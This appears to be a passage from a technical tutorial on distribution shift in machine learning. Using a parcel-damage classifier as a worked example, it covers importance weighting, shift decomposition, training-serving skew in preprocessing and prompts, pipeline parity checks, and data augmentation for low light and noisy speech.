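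### Importance weights and effective sample size

If the difference lies only in the mix of inputs, the team can correct its error estimate without new labels. The importance weight of an input is

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

A bright photograph has a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, and a dim one has a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Multiplying each mistake on the training mix by its weight before averaging gives 0.9 × 0.67 × 2% + 0.1 × 4 × 15% = 7.2%, the deployment error from the first section. Developers can also use these weights in training.

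For inputs that don't fall into clear categories, the domain classifier can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and gives a probability π that an input came from deployment, the input's weight is π / (1 − π). A dim photograph should get π = 0.8, which again gives a weight of 4.

Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. The effective sample size estimates how much information remains:

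n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose the team has 10,000 labelled images in the training mix, 9,000 bright and 1,000 dim. Their weights add up to 10,000 and their squared weights add up to 20,000, so n_eff = 10,000² / 20,000 = 5,000. The 10,000 images are therefore about as informative as 5,000 images from deployment.

The formula is a rule of thumb because it uses only the weights. Here it overstates the precision of the estimate, because the model often gets the heavily weighted images wrong. A direct calculation gives a standard error of about 0.47 points for the 7.2% estimate, the same as roughly 3,000 random deployment images would give.

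Weighting gets worse quickly as a condition becomes rarer in training. If only 10 of the 10,000 images were dim, each would have a weight of 400, and the effective sample size would be 62.

Weighting cannot correct for a deployment condition that is absent from training. Calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no examples to apply it to. Suppose 5% of deployment photographs show transparent packaging, which the training data lack, and the weighted error on everything else is 7.2%. The overall error could then be anywhere from 6.8% to 11.8%. The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. It is still 5,000 because the formula includes only images the team has. A better check is to look for deployment inputs that the domain classifier identifies as deployment data with near certainty.

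Weighting also relies on the earlier assumption that dim photographs in deployment resemble those in training. If they don't, the true error may differ from 7.2%, but the weighted estimate will stay the same.

### A bound on error under shift

It would be useful to have a formula that turns a measured distance into a guaranteed maximum error. The best-known result of this kind comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). For any model h in a chosen class of models, such as all neural networks of a given design, it states that

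e_deploy(h) ≤ e_train(h) + D + λ

Here e_train(h) and e_deploy(h) are the model's expected errors under the two distributions. D measures how far apart the inputs are, as the models in the class could distinguish them. To find it, take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree with each other on training inputs and on deployment inputs. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models. (In the paper's notation, it is half the HΔH-divergence.)

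The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single model in the class can achieve. It is small if "damaged" means the same thing in both places and the class includes a good model, but large if the meaning has changed, because then no model can do well in both.

For the parcel classifier, two models that agree on every bright photograph and disagree on every dim one would disagree on 10% of training photographs and 40% of deployment photographs. If the class includes such a pair, D is 0.3, and it can't be higher than the total variation distance. The bound is then 3.3% + 30% + λ, or at least 33.3%, while the actual error is 7.2%.

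The bound is rarely useful as a number. D describes the worst pair of models in the class, and the model in question may be far less sensitive to the difference between the two datasets. With flexible networks and real photographs, which differ in many small ways, D can approach 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Calculating D exactly would require searching every pair of large networks, which is infeasible, and calculating λ requires labels from deployment, which the team could use to measure the error directly. The bound is more useful as a reminder that similar inputs don't ensure low deployment error if λ is large.

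### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Suppose the warehouse starts to count crushed corners as damage. The photographs are the same, so p(x) hasn't changed, and neither have the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the MMD, the domain classifier's accuracy or the importance weights. The parcel model's outputs are the same too, because they depend only on the photographs. But the correct answer for every parcel with a crushed corner is now different. Any method that uses only unlabelled inputs will give the same result under the old rule and the new one.

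A concept shift may coincide with a visible change, such as when a new client brings both new boxes and a stricter standard. An alarm can then prompt the team to investigate, but it won't measure the effect of the new standard. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites other researchers' theorems on the impossibility of predicting how much a model will degrade.

With suitable assumptions, unlabelled data can still help separate other kinds of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) first tests whether a hospital's images differ from the reference images. If they do, it estimates how common the disease is at the hospital, adjusts the reference data to match, and tests again. If the difference disappears, it attributes the shift to the frequency of disease. If some difference remains, the images themselves must have changed. The method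 relies on a good estimate of the disease's frequency, and it could still miss a change in how the hospital's doctors define the disease.

Detecting concept shift therefore requires some labels from deployment, though often not many. If the parcel team labels 200 dim photographs from the warehouse and the model gets 25% wrong, the standard error is about 3 points. The team can then conclude that the error rate is higher than the 15% it measured on the training data.

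### Splitting a drop in performance

Suppose the error on dim images in deployment really is 25%, while the error on bright images is still 2%. The total error is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 25% = 11.2%, compared with 3.3% on the training mix. To split the rise of 7.9 points, the team can change one thing at a time:

- Changing the mix while keeping the old error rates raises the error from 3.3% to 7.2%, or 3.9 points.
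- Raising the error on dim images from 15% to 25% takes it from 7.2% to 11.2%, or 4.0 points.

The split depends on which change is counted first. If the error on dim images rises first, while they are still 10% of the total, that rise adds 1.0 point and the change in the mix then adds 6.9. Both splits are correct, and the team should choose the one that matches the repair it is considering. Bringing the dim-image error back to 15% would save 4.0 points. Better lamps that restored the training mix would save 6.9 points if the remaining dim images stayed as difficult as they are now. The savings overlap, so doing both would save 7.9 points rather than 10.9.

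Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for inputs that don't divide into two convenient categories. It compares how the model performs in the two places on a "shared distribution" of inputs that are common in both, because the relation between input and answer can only be compared where both datasets have examples. They define it as

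s(x) ∝ p_train(x) p_deploy(x) / (p_train(x) + p_deploy(x))

For the parcels, the shared mix is 82% bright and 18% dim. The model's error on this mix is 4.4% with the training error rates and 6.2% with the deployment ones. The total rise then has three parts:

| Step | Error | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix to shared mix, training error rates | 3.3% to 4.4% | 1.1 points |
| Training error rates to deployment error rates, shared mix | 4.4% to 6.2% | 1.8 points |
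| Shared mix to deployment mix, deployment error rates | 6.2% to 11.2% | 5.0 points |

The first part comes from harder inputs that both datasets contain, the second from a changed relation between inputs and answers, and the third from inputs that are rare or missing in training. Cai and colleagues note that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary, so adding them together is often reasonable.

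With real data, the method trains a domain classifier and uses its probabilities to weight both datasets towards the shared distribution. It needs labelled deployment examples, but far fewer than training a new model would take. It doesn't work if the training and deployment inputs don't overlap, or for scores that aren't averages over cases.

They tested it on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. In one test, they trained a model on West Virginia data that left out education, then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy in Maryland was 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to employment and 2.1 points to the different mix of people. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

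They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. By their method, 17.2 points of the drop came from people who were rare or missing in training, and almost nothing came from the other two parts. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, weighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The part from rare or missing inputs was still the largest in that case, at 5.2 points compared with 2.0 for harder shared inputs, so a team that looked only at the largest part might have paid for new data it didn't need.

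The method can also show why a remedy fails. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns an internal description of each input that makes training and deployment hard to tell apart, which amounts to reducing D in the bound above. Cai and colleagues applied one to satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. In an ordinary network, the whole 7.4-point drop came from a change in the mix of internal descriptions. DANN reduced that part to 1.7 points, but a change in the relation between the descriptions and the correct labels added 5.3 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the newer images than the ordinary network.

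In the parcel example, the error on images in the "dim" category may have risen because the warehouse is darker than the training photographs (covariate shift within the category) or because the staff apply a stricter standard (concept shift). The team would have to look at the photographs and their labels to find out which. A small average drop in performance can also include large drops for a few groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes tests for covariate and outcome shifts, overall and in more detail.

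### Which kinds of shift dominate in real datasets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five datasets of tables, covering income, health insurance, moving house, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They trained models on one place or period and tested them on another. In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these, a changed relation between inputs and answers accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for the share "primarily" due to such changes.)

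When an income model trained on data from California was applied to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and concept shift accounted for 89% of the drop. When a public health insurance model trained on 2010 data was used in 2017, its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of the drop.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the main reason. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because of local wages, which the table doesn't record. Concept shift therefore depends on what the inputs include, as the education example showed. They expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to give the right answer. Their figures depend on the places they chose, and most of their comparisons are across places rather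 than over time.

Concept shift also makes it harder to choose a model. The study compared 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. When the researchers artificially changed only the mix of ages, the models that did well on the training population mostly did well on the new one too (R² = 0.84). The relation was weak when the shift was from California to Puerto Rico (R² = 0.19). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a retitled revision of the study, reports that algorithms designed to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones. A team that works with tabular data is therefore likely to gain more from a small labelled sample from deployment than from a more sensitive test on unlabelled inputs.

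### Text and large pretrained models

Text has no obvious set of factors to compare, so researchers usually convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used embeddings to study real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. One of its four measures, MAUVE, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. Scores range from near 0, when the samples hardly overlap, to near 1, when they are very similar.

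The researchers built 192 pairs of training and deployment conditions, which differed in time, user group or location. For each pair, they fine-tuned one language model on prompts from the training condition and another, the "oracle", on prompts from the deployment condition. Both models then answered the same deployment prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

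| Difference between training and deployment | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the same pool had a MAUVE score of 0.96, so all three differences are real. The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average share of comparisons that the model lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy.

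The measured distance poorly predicts how much performance drops. Prompts from another user group were slightly closer to the training data than prompts from later months, but the models lost to the oracle about twice as often on them. The study's design may explain part of this. In the time comparisons, the oracle's training period included the other model's, which probably made the two models more similar. Heavy users also tended to send the same template repeatedly, so an oracle trained on their group may have learned from near-copies of the test prompts. Language may account for some of the difference in the location comparisons, since one of the example prompts from Paris is in French although the study was meant to cover only English.

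Within the time comparisons, distance and losses both grew with the delay. *TabMF* (2026) found a similar relation in tabular data. The distance between its embeddings of training and deployment datasets had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published drop in accuracy, though across only nine tasks. A distance may therefore be useful for ranking similar shifts, such as successive months of the same service, even if it can't compare a shift to a new month with a shift to a new country.

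In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning signals that need no labels can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. They studied two pretrained models that take a labelled table as input and classify new rows without further training. They compared 15 existing signals on 14 datasets, in batches of 128 rows, and set each to raise an alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed. On one dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 signals raised an alarm practically every time. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) caught most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm practically every time on five of the seven harmless ones.

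Their own detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while still answering correctly on a small labelled set of familiar rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, the two aims conflict and the error on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are different, the model can do both, so the error falls and the detector flags the batch.

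With the better of the two models in each case, the detector caught at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets. On four of the seven harmless ones, it avoided false alarms at least 92% of the time. On two others, a bank marketing dataset and one on hospital readmissions, it nearly always raised a false alarm. These results somewhat overstate what a real team could expect, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data, which a real team wouldn't have, to choose a training setting for each dataset. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting. The detector does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.

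## Preparing data the same way in training and in deployment

Even when the raw data match, a model can receive different numbers in deployment than in training. Preprocessing, the fixed steps that turn a raw input into those numbers, often exists in two versions. Researchers write one for training, and engineers write another for a phone, a camera or a server. In the project behind *SPIRA* (2025), a system that detects respiratory insufficiency, developers had to implement the input processing in both the training code and the server code. Engineers call a mismatch between the two versions training-serving skew.

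*USDB* (2026), a paper on the storage system behind ByteDance's recommendation models, reports that models often improve in offline training and then do worse in live tests. A main cause is that the user histories in the training data differ from those available when the model makes a prediction. For example, the signal that someone watched a long video may arrive hours late. If the training data include it anyway, the model learns to rely on information it won't have in deployment.

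### Capture and decoding

When a camera in the parcel warehouse takes a photograph, its image signal processor turns the sensor readings into a picture by correcting colours and reducing noise, and the camera then compresses the picture into a file. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) tested how much this processing matters by mounting five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room. The phones photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and one image classifier labelled all the photographs.

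Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right about one phone's photograph and wrong about another's. The researchers call this "instability". It doesn't show up in average accuracy because the classifier fails on different pictures for different phones.

They then converted the same raw files with ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two image processors. This alone produced 14% instability. Saving the same photographs in four file formats produced almost 10% instability, although accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points.

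Next, software decodes the file into red, green and blue values. Different decoders can produce slightly different values from the same file, partly because some use faster, approximate calculations. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect on 26 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Switching to another decoder after training lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the model.

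### Filtering

Many teams remove poor images before training. Suppose the parcel team's quality filter removes the blurriest 20% of photographs from both its training and test data. The classifier misjudges 4% of the rest, so the team reports an error rate of 4%. On the blurry photographs, its error rate would be 30%. If the warehouse has no such filter, the actual error rate is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%

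In 10,000 photographs, that makes 920 mistakes where the team expected 400.

One solution is to apply the same filter in the warehouse. The filter then refuses 2,000 photographs, and the classifier makes 320 mistakes on the 8,000 that remain. The team should report both the 4% error rate and the 20% refusal rate, because the error rate alone leaves out most of the burden. Someone has to retake each refused photograph or inspect the parcel by hand, and in a clinic a refused image could mean a second appointment. The team should also count refusals separately for each condition. If most blurry photographs come from the dimly lit night shift, that shift will do most of the extra work.

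The other solution is to keep poor photographs in the training data. Suppose this lowers the error on blurry photographs to 15% but raises it to 4.5% on the rest. The overall error is then 6.6%, with no refusals. As with dim photographs, more examples help only if the damage is still visible and the labelers can see it too. A team can combine the two approaches by training on moderately blurry photographs and refusing the unreadable ones. In either case, the test data should include every kind of photograph the camera will produce, so that the team can measure any harm the filter does to performance.

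Software can also filter data without anyone intending it. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (Iglovikov and Kosarevsky, 2026) compared the speed of 12 decoders on a set that included pictures sent through social media. One decoder rejected all 276 WhatsApp files with a particular irregularity in their headers, while the other 11 accepted them. To time every decoder on the same files, the researchers dropped all 276, which reduced WhatsApp's share of the set from 17% to 3%. That was reasonable for a speed test, but a training pipeline that skips unreadable files could lose most of one source the same way.

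### Resizing

The software then shrinks the photograph to the size the model expects, often 224 by 224 pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one original pixel for each new one. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of several. Two libraries can also implement the same method differently. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains that when an image shrinks, the averaging should cover a wider area of the original. Several libraries keep the area fixed, which skips some pixels and can turn fine detail into false patterns.

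In the *SysNoise* experiments, ResNet-50, a common network, scored 76.6% when both the training and test images were resized with the Pillow library's bilinear method. Its score fell to 75.3% when the test images were instead resized with the bilinear method from another library, OpenCV, and to 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method.

Even when training and test images have the same resolution, the objects in them can appear at different sizes. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, studied the usual way of preparing photographs for image classifiers. In training, the software cuts a random region out of each photograph and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, it shrinks the whole photograph and takes the central 224 by 224 pixels. On average, an object appears about 0.8 times as large in the test version as in the training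 version.

The researchers tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on larger images, which makes the objects larger again. Accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Larger images also change the range of values that reach the network's last layers. When they briefly retrained those layers at the larger size, accuracy reached 79.0% at 384 pixels. The parcel team should therefore compare both the image dimensions and how large parcels appear in the two pipelines.

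*Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) notes that training and evaluation pipelines for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 still typically differ in this way. Newer vision transformers divide an image into patches, or tokens, so a larger image produces more tokens. In *Spread Too Thin* (2026), 7 of 11 such models became more accurate with twice as many tokens as in training, but all 11 lost much of their accuracy with sixteen times as many. Correcting the models' attention scores, which needs no retraining, typically recovered only a quarter to a third of the loss.

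Some models that answer questions about images choose their token grid, or how they cut an image into tiles, based on the image's dimensions. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) points out that a small resize can therefore change both the pixels and how the model divides them. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), several models improved when the researchers enlarged images by half, while others got worse immediately.

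### Colour, scaling and number format

Finally, the software puts the colour values in the order and range the model expects. OpenCV loads colours as blue, green, red by default, while Pillow uses red, green, blue, so switching libraries between training and deployment swaps red and blue unless the code reorders them. If the training code divides pixel values by 255 and the deployment code doesn't, the model receives numbers 255 times too large. Either mistake can occur without an error message.

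Some chips also store images in a format that separates brightness from colour, then convert them back with small errors. Others run the model with less precise numbers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the *SysNoise* classifiers lost after each change:

| Change after training | ResNet-50 | Range across 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| Another decoder (average) | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.98 |
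| Another resizing method (average) | 0.75 | 0.21 to 4.02 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.05 to 1.21 |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 0.04 to 1.12 |
| Combined | 3.95 | 2.32 to 9.97 |

For some models, the combined figure includes a rounding difference inside the network. The figure comes from a deliberately bad combination, so most real systems should lose less accuracy. But a loss of 3.95 points would leave ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34. The largest loss was in a tiny model built for microcontrollers.

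The steps that process the model's output have to match too. In object detection, software converts that output into boxes around objects, and conventions differ on whether to add one pixel to a box's width and height. Using the wrong convention lowered mean average precision, the usual detection score, by between 2.2 and 3.4 points.

### Prompts and templates

For a language model, the software assembles a prompt by adding a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, and wrapping the conversation in a template that marks who wrote each part.

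Small changes in this wrapping can have large effects. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the best and worst scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by 18 to 29 points for three small open models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but most separators did far better than "?", and the model's average was 69%.

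The template a developer supplies with a model isn't always the best one for a given task. In *CaLLM* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.31 on one set of tasks with a generic template and 0.21 with its own, but on another set the two templates scored nearly the same. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), using the models' own chat templates lowered the accuracy of all six models tested. A team therefore has to test with the exact template it will deploy.

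Some of these differences arise because software can't parse the answers, rather than because the model reasons worse. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models and found that much of the effect of format on accuracy depended on whether software could parse the answer. System prompts can also affect whether a model follows the required format. In an experiment in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a small model had to answer only "True" or "False". Without worked examples, it almost always followed the format when a system prompt told it to, and almost never otherwise.

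Fine-tuning can make a model more dependent on its prompt. *Augur* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that scored 73% with its deployed prompt. With a generic prompt it scored 0%, because it proposed actions that weren't on the permitted list. The test had only 11 cases, so 73% is a rough figure, but the drop is clear. Most of these experiments used small open models, and newer or larger ones may behave differently.

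### Precision and serving software

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). The paper also summarizes a study by Kurtic and colleagues with more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. In that study, an 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss, 8-bit integers caused a loss of 1% to 3%, and 4-bit weights often did about as well as 8-bit ones.

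Other results at 4 bits are less reassuring. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that losses depended heavily on the quantization method and the task. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 3% of its overall score on a set of health questions but 26.8% on emergencies. That figure is uncertain, because the study attributes another model's apparent 9.3% gain on the same test to a likely flaw in the automated scoring. Still, a team that quantizes a model should measure important groups of questions separately. Even 8-bit formats can reduce performance. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that they didn't harm Qwen3 models on agent tasks, but Llama 4 Maverick did worse.

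Changing a setting can also invalidate earlier measurements, even when the model stays the same. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, using a cutoff meant to make the set contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested cutoffs that were set at one temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and used at another. On a difficult exam benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the temperatures matched, 84% on average when they differed, and 72% in the worst pairings.

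Differences in serving software can affect training. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually generates answers and another calculates the model's updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, because they order and round their calculations differently. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces much of this mismatch to BF16, a common 16-bit format, and recommends FP16, which is eight times as precise. In *Relax* (2026), switching to FP16 cut the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. Training progressed faster at first, but the final results were similar.

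### Using one pipeline

The most reliable remedy is to use one version of the code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends sharing transformation code between training and deployment. For a system that ranks job candidates, *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a single versioned configuration that assembles the model's input in both training and deployment. A team can also save the exact inputs the deployed model received and train on those. Saving everything takes too much storage at ByteDance's scale, so the company saves only the most recent actions and timestamps and rebuilds the rest from stored history.

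If a model has to run on many devices, the team can train it on several versions of the pipeline. *SysNoise* trained a ResNet-50 with a resizing method chosen at random for each training step. The model scored between 75.8% and 76.4% across the six methods tested, while one trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%. Adapting the model automatically during use worked less well. With one such method, changing the decoder lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 4.8 points, up from 1.0 without it.

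### The parity check

A parity check tests whether two pipelines give the same results for the same raw inputs. The reference pipeline should be the one used to measure the reported accuracy, with any random cropping turned off.

1. Collect raw inputs from deployment. Include awkward ones, such as very large files, rotated photographs, pictures from messaging apps and, for a language model, long conversations in several languages.
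2. Fix all random settings, or repeat each run enough times to average them out.
3. Run every input through both pipelines and save the result of each step: the decoded pixels, the filter's decision, the resized image, the scaled values, the model's output and the final decision. For a language model, save the complete prompt and its tokens.
4. Find the first step at which the results differ.
5. Compare the differences with a tolerance set in advance, and count the decisions that changed.
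6. Repeat the check after every change to the software, model format, prompt or hardware.

Cidon and colleagues used step 4 to explain small differences in the results from five phones that ran the same classifier on the same files. They computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each decoded image. Two phones produced different hashes from the other three, which suggested that the JPEG decoder was the cause. The differences in results disappeared when the researchers used PNG files instead.

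Step 2 matters because randomness can look like a preprocessing fault. In *LoopQ* (2026), the same robot control model completed 86.6% of 2,016 tasks on one engine and 82.9% on another. The first engine drew new random noise for each action, while the second reused a fixed sample. This difference in noise accounted for about half of the gap. A preprocessing mismatch might explain the rest, but the experiment didn't prove it.

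Comparing hashes works for steps whose outputs should match exactly, such as decoding with the same library or splitting text into tokens. Numerical steps need a tolerance, for example a difference of at most one brightness level per pixel. For the layers inside a network, a team can measure how closely the values from training and deployment point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this measure to show that small rounding differences on a mobile chip could grow from layer to layer until the values no longer resembled the originals.

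The most important tolerance is for the share of final decisions that change. If the parcel team finds no changes in 1,000 photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 photographs without a change.

The team should also compare the pipelines photograph by photograph. Suppose the model makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 photographs with the training pipeline and 45 with the deployment pipeline. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.08, which many teams would dismiss. But if 17 decisions changed from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, a paired test gives about 0.0007. *Compress and Forget* (2026) found losses from 8-bit numbers in two of three models after switching to paired tests. The original analysis had missed these losses.

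If another company hosts the model, the team may not know when the software changes. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that providers of the same open models differed in the length of text they accepted and in how they handled requests and errors. A provider can also switch number formats or software over time, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, so the team should repeat the check on a schedule as well.

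A parity check can't detect differences that arise before the raw file exists. If the warehouse buys a camera with a different image processor, both pipelines will process its files identically and the check will pass. To find that difference, the team has to photograph the same parcels with the old and new cameras.

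## Using data augmentation to imitate deployment conditions

If the parcel team has too few dim photographs, the best remedy is usually to take more in the warehouse. When that is too slow or expensive, the team can train on altered copies of the photographs it already has, which is called data augmentation. Each time the training program loads an example (x, y), it picks a transformation t at random from a chosen set, such as "darken by a factor of 4 to 12", and trains the model on the altered input t(x) with the original answer y. Training then minimizes the loss on (t(x), y) averaged over both the examples and the transformations, rather than the loss on (x, y) averaged over the examples alone.

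Augmentation has to leave the original label correct and produce inputs that resemble what the model will receive in deployment. A team can darken a photograph of a dented parcel only as long as the dent stays visible. Mirroring the photograph keeps the label correct and may improve accuracy in general, but it doesn't prepare the model for dim light. Because augmentation reuses the old labels, it can't help with concept shift, which requires new ones.

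### Why a darkened photograph differs from a dim one

Suppose part of the warehouse has a ninth of the light in the training photographs. Dividing every pixel value in those photographs by nine makes them as dark as real photographs from that area, but leaves them with too little noise.

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies at random. If the average number is N, the standard deviation is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N / √N = √N. For a pixel that receives 900 photons on average in bright light:

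| | Signal | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright photograph | 900 | 30 | 30 |
| Bright photograph divided by nine | 100 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Real photograph with a ninth of the light | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing by three shrinks the signal and the noise together, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 30. In real dim light the ratio falls to a third of that, and a shallow dent may disappear in the noise. The team can correct the imitation by adding random noise after dividing. Variances add, so raising the noise's standard deviation from 3.3 to 10 takes extra noise with a variance of 10² − 3.3² ≈ 89, or a standard deviation of about 9.4.

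This works only on raw sensor values, which are roughly proportional to the amount of light. In a JPEG, the camera's processing has already changed the brightness and the noise. The team should therefore alter the raw files and then apply the camera's usual processing.

The calculation also leaves out other kinds of noise. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) models noise from the pixel circuits and from rounding to digital values. If the circuits in the example added noise with a standard deviation of 10 at any light level, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall from about 28 to about 7, a quarter of its original value instead of a third. Many researchers approximate photon and circuit noise with a single Gaussian distribution. According to *ELVIS* (2025), this approximation is good enough in bright conditions but inaccurate in low light.

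Researchers disagree about how well formulas can imitate real sensor noise. In the 2020 study, a noise-removal network trained only on synthetic noise did as well as if it had been trained on extensive real data. *Learning Physics-Informed Noise Models from Dark Frames for Low-Light Raw Image Denoising* (2023) reports that the same noise model still falls short of real sensor noise. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) notes that noise varies widely between sensors because their circuits and signal processing differ. The parcel team would therefore need separate noise settings for its old and new cameras.

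The order of the changes matters too. To imitate snow at night, *IG-Diff* (2026) adds the snowflakes first and then darkens the whole picture. In the opposite order, the snowflakes come out too bright.

### Setting the ranges from deployment data

The team already has two weeks of light readings from the warehouse. Suppose the readings from the dim area mostly lie between a twelfth and a quarter of the training light. The team can draw each darkening factor from these readings, so that light levels common in the dim area are also common in the augmented data. It should extend the range a little if it expects darker days later in the year. If the old camera hangs in the darkest corner, the team should also pair that camera's noise with the darkest readings instead of choosing the two settings independently.

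The same data can be used to decide what share of the photographs to alter. Darkening a third of the bright training photographs would raise the share of dim ones from 10% to 40%, matching the share in deployment (10% + 90% × ⅓ = 40%).

Some augmentation settings are hard to measure directly but can be learned from real photographs. In *Sensor Transfer*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) used such photographs to train a network to set the blur, exposure, noise, colour temperature and colour fringing applied to synthetic street scenes. The altered scenes were better than the originals as training data for detecting objects in real street scenes.

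To check how well darkened photographs imitate dim ones, the team can photograph the same parcels in bright and dim light, darken the bright photographs, and compare their noise with that in the real dim ones. It can also train a domain classifier to distinguish darkened photographs from real dim ones, then examine the photographs it classifies most confidently to see what the imitation lacks.

### Noise and echo in speech

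Augmentation works especially well for speech recorded at a distance, because the physics is simple. When someone claps in a room, a microphone picks up the direct sound followed by many fainter echoes. This pattern is the room impulse response, h. Every instant of speech produces the same pattern at its own volume, and the microphone records the sum. Mathematically, this is a convolution of the clean speech s with h, written h ∗ s. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, build each distant recording as

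y = h ∗ s + Σ (hₖ ∗ nₖ) + d

where each nₖ is a recorded noise, such as a fan, and d is the microphone's own noise. Each noise source has its own impulse response hₖ because it is in a different part of the room.

The signal-to-noise ratio is usually given in decibels, as 10 × log₁₀(speech energy / noise energy). At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the energy of the noise. If a fan recording has the same energy as the speech, multiplying the fan's waveform by √0.1 ≈ 0.32 gives 10 dB. Saini and colleagues measure the ratio after adding the echoes, because a room changes the loudness of the speech and the noise by different amounts.

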